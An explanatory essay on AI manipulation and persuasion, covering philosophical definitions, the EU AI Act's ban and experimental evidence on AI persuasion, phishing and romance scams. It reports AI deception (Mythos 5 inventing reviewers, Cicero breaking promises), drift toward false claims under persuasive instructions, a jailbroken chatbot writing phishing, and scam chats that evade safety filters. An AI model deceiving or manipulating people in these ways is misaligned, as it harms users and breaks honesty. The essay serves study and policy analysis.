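Mythos 5 used deception when it invented reviewers to win over a software maintainer. Most AI influence on people's beliefs is harder to classify. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind may have informed her, misled her or worn her down, and she could give the same answer to an opinion poll in each case.

### Four kinds of influence

Suppose a woman wants her brother to take the train to a wedding instead of flying. She can *persuade* him by pointing out that the train is cheaper and stops near the church. He knows she is trying to change his mind, and he can judge her reasons. She can *deceive* him by saying the airline has cancelled his flight when she knows it hasn't. Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Or she can *coerce* him by threatening to tell their parents about his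 gambling debts if he flies. He can still think clearly, but she has left him only one acceptable choice.

She could also send him accurate reports of three recent plane crashes on the night he plans to book. The reports would make flying seem much more dangerous than it is, which is *manipulation* without falsehood. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example and treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

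An appeal to emotion doesn't have to be manipulative. A photograph of a smoker's lungs may frighten people without telling them anything new, but their fear is proportionate to the danger of smoking.

### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers agree about many examples of manipulation but not about what the examples have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes the main accounts and the problems with each.

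One idea is that manipulation *bypasses reason*. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such advertisements worked as well as people imagine. Eric Cave develops a version of this idea that covers appeals to unconscious motives, though he doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way. The bypassing idea fits guilt trips poorly, because a man who visits his mother out of guilt she has made him feel has usually thought about it a good deal. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include guilt trips, but it would also wrongly include dressing up for a job interview. Massimo Renzo avoids both problems by arguing that manipulators use a person's reasoning and make it go wrong.

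Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily detect. The definition fits gaslighting, where someone makes another person doubt her own judgement, because she would resist if she noticed. It fits poorly when a teenager nags his parents for a phone, since they know what he wants and how he is trying to get it.

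Robert Noggle, Claudia Mills and Anne Barnhill have defended different versions of the *trickery* account, on which a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or a bad reason disguised as a good one. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who tricks Othello into groundless jealousy, and the crash reports fit too. Peer pressure is difficult for the account because boys who urge a friend to smoke may tell him nothing false, and he may be right that they will think less of him if he refuses.

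Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In their example, a patient takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. But pressure explains little of what Iago does, because he succeeds mostly by lying. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works through it.

AI researchers often prefer the hidden-influence account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user can't see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls this account the most influential view in the field, but warns that covertness is only a proxy for manipulation. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophical paper, calls the trickery account the most influential view before rejecting it.

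Joel Rudinow combined the accounts in 1978, defining manipulation as either deception or playing on a person's supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases than any single account, but it doesn't explain why two such different things share a name. Shlomo Cohen thinks no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the concept. Barnhill advises identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. This approach suits AI well because investigators can check whether a chatbot lied or concealed its purpose without first agreeing on a definition of manipulation.

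### Whether a machine can manipulate without meaning to

Many definitions of manipulation require intention. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as one in which an agent *intentionally* influences someone's attitudes. Such definitions are hard to apply to a program that tries thousands of notifications and keeps whichever ones bring people back to an app. It may settle on "Your friends are wondering where you are". A person who chose those words would probably be trying to make users feel guilty, but the program selects them only because more users return.

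People can also manipulate without clearly meaning to. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and the presents make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate someone just by wanting them to do something and being reckless about how to bring it about. Michael Klenk's account fits the notification program even better. He defines manipulation as influencing someone without regard for whether the method reveals good reasons to them. Other philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame a designer who took too little care.

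Carroll and colleagues wanted to describe manipulation that no designer had intended. They identify four features without combining them into a final definition.

The first is *incentive*. A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can check for one by drawing a diagram of causes. If a path runs from the system's action, through the person's state of mind, to the reward, the incentive exists:

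recommended video → viewer's mood → more watching → reward

The system may still fail to act on the incentive, for example because it had too little training. It has more opportunity to act on it if training rewards results over a long period, since a feed needs many recommendations to make someone addicted.

A system has *intent* if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. It doesn't need to be conscious, and its designers remain responsible for what it does. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. A system shows some evidence of intent if it changes its tactics when people stop responding and so keeps its influence over them.

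*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

Judging *harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but it is unclear which alternative to use. Without a particular video feed, a viewer might have used a competitor's feed, or none. People also disagree about which changes are harmful, especially political ones.

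Chatbots can acquire an incentive to manipulate much as OpenAI's agents learned to cheat. Developers train them partly on people's approval of their answers. If people approve of answers given in an authoritative tone even when the answers are wrong, training rewards that tone.

### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

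1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The changed behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.
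5. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

Under the guidelines, a subliminal technique might be an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances. The ban can apply even when the person knows about the technique but can't resist it, so it is broader than the hidden-influence account.

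The guidelines apply the ban even if the provider meant no harm, though the word "purposefully" seems to require intention. They make an exception if the effect was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had proposed interpreting the word in terms of incentive, intent and covertness, so that a machine could act purposefully without reasoning like a person.

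The ban has two exclusions that matter for chatbots. An emotional appeal is lawful if it is transparent and accurate. A chatbot that misleads people by making things up also doesn't break the ban if its provider has warned users that this can happen.

The harm may be financial, physical or psychological. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale and duration, and on how vulnerable the victims are. Political influence will often not meet the condition of significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting can significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm.

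IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels* reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities gained the power to enforce the prohibitions on 2 August 2026. There appears to be no public decision under Article 5(1)(a) so far. The Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, when it investigated X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool in January, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). People can now complain to the AI Office about suspected violations, though not anonymously. The maximum fine for breaking a newer ban in the same article is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

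A fine doesn't compensate the person harmed. Lagodinsky and Vogelezang (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, criticize the Act for assuming that compliance will prevent harm. They add that victims would face an almost impossible burden of proof since the Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. The ban also fits companion apps poorly. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that its drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind. In September the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar chatbots open to children from simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency.

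### Five cases

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same cases:

- **Accurate facts:** A chatbot tells a voter that it is arguing for a new tram line, then gives her forty accurate facts in ten minutes.
- **Inaccurate facts:** The chatbot does the same, but ten of the facts are false.
- **Flattery:** A man is distressed after a row with his sister, and a chatbot tells him that he is right about everything.
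- **False lover:** A swindler's bot poses as a woman's lover and asks her for £3,000 for a plane ticket.
- **Feed:** A video app selects whatever will keep a student watching, and she is still awake at two in the morning.

The table uses the strict version of the bypassing account, on which manipulation avoids reasoning altogether.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Article 5(1)(a) |
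|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate facts | No | No | Only if the selection misleads | No | No |
| Inaccurate facts | No | Partly | Yes, on some versions | No | Unlikely without significant harm |
| Flattery | No | If he doesn't notice it | Yes, on some versions | No | Only with significant harm |
| False lover | No | Yes | Yes | If the "lover" threatens to leave | Probably |
| Feed | Partly | Partly | Arguably | No | Doubtful |

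Romance fraud is the clearest case of manipulation, yet the strict bypassing account excludes it because the victim still reasons. She may think for days about whether to send the money, but her reasoning goes wrong because she believes in a man who doesn't exist. An account that excludes romance fraud is too narrow to be much use in judging chatbots.

When the facts are accurate, much depends on the chatbot having said that it is arguing for the tram, because the voter can then allow for its bias and look up the case against. If it had posed as a neutral adviser and given her the same forty facts, it would have hidden its purpose, and its one-sided selection would have been much more misleading. The number of facts matters too. If she gives in only because she can't check forty claims in ten minutes, the chatbot has worn her down more than it has convinced her.

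Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whether the inaccurate facts count as manipulation. Mills holds that a manipulator must know that the reasons are bad, so a chatbot that repeats errors from its training data is only mistaken. Jason Hanna looks at whether the reasons are in fact bad, which makes it easier to conclude that the chatbot is manipulating. The same disagreement applies to the flattering chatbot, which may have no view about who was right in the quarrel.

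The flattered man is vulnerable, but his distress alone wouldn't be covered by the Act's separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which applies only to those due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(a) would require showing that the flattery changed a decision, such as whether to break with his sister, and caused him significant harm.

Carroll and colleagues' four features separate the cases differently. The feed has the clearest incentive, because its training rewards it for holding people's attention, but whether it harms the student is disputable. The false lover is covert and harmful, and the bot may plan its messages carefully. But if the bot runs on a general-purpose model, its training probably never rewarded it for obtaining money. In that case the incentive comes from the swindler, and a regulator who looked only for bad incentives in training would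 miss him.

### Which findings about persuasion are evidence of manipulation

Persuasion experiments usually compare people's opinions before and after a conversation. A change shows that the conversation influenced them, but not how. If participants knew that the AI was arguing for one side, and its claims were accurate and fairly chosen, the result is evidence of persuasion only. This is true even if the effect is very large, because good arguments can change minds too.

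False claims are evidence of misinformation at least, and of deception if the AI was trying to mislead people. To show that the false claims persuaded people, researchers need to compare the conversation with a similar one that contains only accurate claims. If both change people's minds equally, the false claims don't explain the persuasion, though they are still objectionable.

Experiments with a concealed objective come closer to measuring manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs, at least briefly, during everyday conversations about advice. A better experiment would tell some participants about the objective. If the effect were smaller for them, at least part of it would depend on concealment. However, this method would miss open pressure. For example, someone may stay on a companion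 app even though she knows it is making her feel guilty about leaving.

A romance scam is evidence of manipulation even if no one has measured a change in the victim's beliefs, and a failed attempt is still an attempt to manipulate. Hours spent with a chatbot or a feed are much weaker evidence, since people also spend hours on things they love. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend. If a student says one hour a night but regularly spends four on an app, there is better reason to think that the app is working against her wishes.

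## How persuasive conversational AI is in experiments

In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, before an audience in San Francisco. The program, which argued that governments should subsidise preschools, was narrow AI in the strict sense, built to search millions of newspaper articles for claims and evidence and arrange them into speeches. Audience support for the subsidies fell from 79% before the debate to 62% afterwards, so Natarajan won. The high initial support put the program at a disadvantage, since it left few people to win over, but the program clearly hadn't matched a skilled debater. Even so, more of the audience said they had learned from the program than from Natarajan.

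Meta's Cicero did better in 2022 at a more restricted task, the game Diplomacy. Seven players make private promises of support and then all move at once, so a player without allies usually loses. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the human average. The score doesn't show how much its messages contributed, because a separate part of the program planned its moves, which also affected its results.

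Meta tried to make Cicero largely honest, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI deception* (2024) that it still deceived its partners. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised to protect England there. The example shows that a system confined to one board game can mislead the people it plays against, but it is weak evidence of how readily a similar system would lie outside the game, because human players often break such promises too.

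The main experiments since then have used general-purpose models told to argue for one side.

### AI against practised persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI against people who were good at persuasion and had a reason to try hard. The experiments included 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

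In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on scales from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a human or an AI, and rated it again. Ratings can drift when people answer the same question twice, so a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. If both groups start at an average of 40, and the persuasion group finishes at 55 while the control group finishes at 42, the effect of persuasion is 13 points.

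The human persuaders included laypeople, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts prepared their issues in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

In the first two experiments, AI moved people by 13.9 points on average. It moved them 8.2 points more than laypeople did, 4.6 more than elite debaters and 5.9 more than canvassers, and no individual human did better than AI.

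Hackenburg and colleagues then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. AI still led by 4.1 points after the coaching, compared with 6.0 points before it, when both leads are measured against only the AI conversations from the same experiment. Coaching may have helped a little.

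The chat software put the human persuaders at some disadvantage. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and it stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could have responded faster. The experiments therefore compare AI with experts who had to compose every message on the spot.

### What a shift of 13 points means

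An average shift of 13 points can occur whether or not anyone changes sides, so it doesn't mean that 13% of people did. Suppose 100 people all rate a proposal at 30. If each of them moves to 43, the average rises by 13 points and everyone is still opposed. The average rises by the same amount if 20 of them jump to 95 and the other 80 don't move, but in that case 20 people have changed sides.

Of those who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different kinds of people. These figures overstate the effect of persuasion, because some people who start just below the midpoint of the scale will cross it without any persuasion. The 48% also covers only initial opponents, so it can't be applied to the whole public.

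### Why the number of claims matters

AI's biggest advantage was speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI conversations to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI was 4.2 points less persuasive, which put it level with the coached debaters.

The researchers think speed helps because it lets AI make more factual claims that someone could check. AI made about 37 of these claims per conversation, while the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over humans.

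The researchers measured the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 4 claims to 12 should add about as much persuasion as going from 12 to 36. Each extra claim adds less than the one before. An AI that already makes 37 claims would need to make more than 100 in total to gain as much again, and few people would read that many.

The experiment with the slowed AI shows that length and speed matter. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason, because slowing the AI changed other things too. Participants found its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less, which fits this explanation, but they also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood. The data also don't show why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular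 listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Earlier experiments help show whether falsehood itself persuades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small or moderate effect.

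The same experiments give better evidence that falsehood is a side effect of trying to persuade. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% for the average system they tested. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

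### Arguing for the right answer and the wrong one

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so those experiments can't show whether people ended up better or worse informed. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz instead. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most had a chat partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human partners earned money when participants chose the answer the partner had argued for.

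| Participant's situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Human argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude helped participants more than human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and did about twice as much harm as they did when it argued for wrong ones. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers. That result is less certain because the human persuaders came from the first experiment, and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned participants between the two experiments.

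Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. On the first question, participants were about 13 percentage points more likely to follow Claude than a human, but the gap narrowed by about a point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mostly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Participants who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less willing to follow it afterwards, whereas the same experience with a human made no significant difference. People can evidently learn to distrust an AI persuader if they sometimes know better, but participants in the political conversations seldom had an easy way to tell whether the AI was wrong.

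Liu and colleagues instead attribute Claude's success to confident language. They found that it used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely", and that these words were linked to compliance. But in the later experiments with debaters and canvassers, AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive. Confident language may help in a short quiz, where Claude wrote about 70 words per question, but it can't explain AI's persuasiveness in general.

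### Getting people to act

People can change their rating on a scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

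The AI's effect was about three times as large as the canvassers', but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The canvassers were also typing to strangers instead of talking to them. The sums were small, whereas AppcoUK's 22,583 real donors gave the charity about £36 each, and nobody knows whether a chatbot could persuade people to give that much.

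In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. These figures are shares of people, not points on a scale of agreement.

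Of the eight instructions tested, telling the model to give information about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine all the methods increased it by 23.7 points. The opinion changes came mainly from people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

The number of claims therefore explains changes of opinion better than it explains action. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on action, but they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. A campaign may still need different chatbots to win over opponents and to get its supporters to turn out.

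### Whether a small model can match a large one

Larger models tended to be more persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but size did not explain all the differences. Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Yet two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, but differed in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. The more persuasive version also beat GPT-4.5, which is thought to be considerably larger. Persuasive skill can evidently vary a good deal among models of similar size, although some of this variation may reflect general ability, since the later training may have improved other skills too.

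The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, moved people by about 6 points before this training and about 9 after it, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The small general-purpose model had help from a much larger one. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a version of GPT-4o chose one. The researchers had trained this version on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. Its role was somewhat like that of the coach Kokotajlo imagined in 2020. When the researchers instead trained the small model directly, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, it didn't clearly improve. The results show that specialised training can make up for size, but not that a small model can match a large one without help.

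In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) improved small models by training them directly with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. The models practised in test environments built from records of people persuading one another. A higher score in such an environment is weaker evidence of persuasiveness than a change in a real person's opinion.

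In the 2025 experiments, giving the models people's initial opinions, or details such as age and party, made surprisingly little difference to persuasion, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Schneier's worry about individually tailored messages looks less serious on this evidence, at least for political argument. Conversation helped much more. Models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, perhaps because they could answer each person's objections without a profile.

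### Experiments in which AI had no advantage

Other researchers have found AI no more persuasive than people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos. In the first experiment, some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that US states offer their residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points. It made no difference whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human.

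In their second experiment, which covered three issues, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such short advertisements are therefore the better choice for most campaigns.

The chatbots in these experiments were older, but their instructions may have mattered as much as their age. Chen and colleagues based the instructions on methods that work for human canvassers, such as listening, showing compassion and building rapport. In the 2025 experiments, models told to use a similar canvassing method were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. The older chatbots also typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as AI put into one message when it beat the debaters. If AI's advantage comes from volume, these chatbots had little chance to use it.

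Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The estimated gap was 0.02 standard deviations. But almost half the participants came from the experiments by Chen and colleagues, and several of the other studies used GPT-3 to write single messages. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average reflects an earlier generation of models. Results also varied widely between studies, which makes the average a poor guide to how persuasive a particular system can be.

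*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models have since become more persuasive. In its two survey experiments, seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In one experiment, however, participants could spend up to 500 seconds with a chatbot, while the video advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds. A campaign would have to persuade voters to give a chatbot that much time.

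### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their issues again, a median of ten months after the original conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new pound about four and a half months after their conversation, and by then neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

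More of the effect remained at shorter follow-ups. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of their first chatbots' effect remained after five weeks, and in the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. These experiments used different models and issues, so the figures can't be combined into a single curve of how the effect fades, but they suggest that much of the loss comes early.

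The ten-month result suggests that some of the change was real, since people who were only trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep pretending for months. It also suggests that one conversation leaves most people close to where they began. This matters less to someone who wants votes on a known date and can hold the conversation a few days before. Repeated conversations might preserve or increase the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

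### Holding attention outside a study

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in a survey, usually for money. People who would never join one may respond differently. AI's lead over human persuaders held in participants' first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but everyone in those subgroups had also volunteered.

The experiments that compared AI with human experts also used only text. A person speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds that a debater took to send 54. AI can speak too, but talking faster than a listener can follow wouldn't help it, so a spoken conversation might remove much of its advantage. It would still find relevant facts faster than most people. The human persuaders were also strangers, and someone might give more weight to a few words from her doctor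 or a friend than to 37 claims from a chatbot.

The most important difference is that outside a study people can ignore the chatbot. For a whole population,

average effect = share of people who have the conversation × effect on those who do

Suppose a city has 100,000 voters (the numbers here are invented). A chatbot that has full conversations with 1,000 of them and moves each by 13 points shifts the city's average by 0.13 points. An advertisement that reaches 50,000 voters and moves each by only one point shifts the average by 0.5 points. The chatbot would need nearly 4,000 full conversations to match the advertisement.

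Chen and colleagues tried to account for this problem in a simulation. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, but that campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many people would agree to chat, and newer models may have changed the costs and the effects.

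Some evidence suggests that people don't find these conversations tedious. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, yet they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. But they had already set aside time for a survey, unlike a voter scrolling through her phone.

Getting people's attention is much less of a problem for a chatbot they already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six of the best-known chatbot services had a combined 121 million daily users in March 2025. The developer of a popular assistant doesn't have to attract people to each conversation, as a campaign does, and could influence many of them by changing which positions the assistant will argue for.

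## Fraud, influence campaigns and harmful attachment to chatbots

Fraudsters get people's attention by writing to large numbers of strangers, and propagandists do so by posting where people already read, but users of companion chatbots seek out the chatbots themselves.

### Cheaper phishing

*Spear phishing* is sending a phishing message written for one particular person. The message mentions things the recipient will recognise, such as a conference where she spoke last month. This used to be expensive because somebody had to look these things up, but AI can do both the research and the writing.

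Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested how well language models can write personalized phishing emails, using 7,741 employees of a German university. Their software searched the web for each email address, had one model write a short profile of the person, and had another write an email based on the profile. For comparison, a researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personal emails to 100 of the employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Other employees received one of two generic emails.

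| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

The human expert's emails were more than twice as effective as the AI's personalised ones, but they cost far more. At seven minutes an email, each click took the expert about 29 minutes, which would cost about $14 at a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour. The AI's emails cost about $0.03 each, or $0.30 per click.

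Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Most of the people who received generic emails had no public profile, so they may have differed in other ways from those who received personalised ones. Among people with profiles, the click rate for generic emails ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across groups, with an average just under 6%. Compared with that average, personalisation came closer to doubling the rate.

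Real attackers might do better, because the university had told its staff to expect a phishing exercise. Unlike the researchers, who had arranged to bypass the spam filter, attackers would have to get past it, but that may not be hard, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. The experiment didn't measure how many of the people who clicked would have gone on to enter a password.

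In a smaller experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups. Of those sent control emails, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those sent fully automated spear phishing and 54% of those sent emails by human experts. With about 25 people in a group, either 54% could easily be 20 points too high or too low, so the equal rates are weak evidence that AI matches human experts.

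The German experiment is more useful for judging whether fraud requires advanced AI. Its models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the one that wrote the emails was a general-purpose model that the researchers had trained further on invented examples of phishing. Criminals can sometimes use commercial chatbots too. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims? (2025)* describes how Meta AI wrote a phishing email without a refusal or warning, although the request stated its malicious purpose. Some of the older volunteers who received the email clicked.

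### Imitated voices and false lovers

A voice-cloning program learns to turn text into speech from recordings of many speakers, and can then imitate a particular person from a sample of her voice. Many of these programs can do nothing else, so they are narrow AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes "distress" scams, in which the victim hears what sounds like a relative in trouble. Americans reported losing over $5 million to them in 2025. The true figure could be higher or lower, because someone who gets a frightening call on a bad line can't easily tell a cloned voice from an actor's.

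A typical romance or investment scam begins with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. The scammer carries on a friendly or romantic conversation for weeks, then recommends an investment website that displays false profits until the victim tries to withdraw money. Most of the scammer's cost is the labour of keeping up these conversations.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to work in guarded compounds. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust. All 34 insiders asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily, to translate, polish messages or draft replies. But nobody described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The insiders said that trafficked labour was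 still cheaper than paying for a model, and that senior staff always handled the final stage, when the victim sends money.

The researchers also tested whether AI could build trust on its own. For a week, 22 volunteers messaged two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that made typing errors, waited before replying and restarted the conversation when it lapsed. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 10 volunteers installed it for the AI and 4 for the human.

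This is good evidence that AI can keep up a pretence for a week with people who aren't expecting it, but much weaker evidence that AI does better than professional swindlers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. They recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which may have appealed to more people. The volunteers also weren't risking any savings.

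Three popular safety filters detected none of the romance-scam conversations the researchers gave them, probably because each message was innocent on its own. For example, a message might ask a lonely person about her day.

### How much money AI-assisted fraud takes

The FBI now publishes separate figures for complaints that mention AI. In 2025 it received 22,364 of them, about 2% of all complaints.

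| Type of crime | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise usually means tricking a company into paying a criminal, often by impersonating one of its managers.

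The shares depend on what victims noticed and chose to report. A woman who never suspected that a chatbot wrote her lover's messages won't mention AI, while a man who saw a fake video of a celebrity probably will, even if people carried out the rest of the scam. The FBI argues that the large gap between AI-related and total investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Many probably don't, but the gap would be the same if AI had played no part in the other cases.

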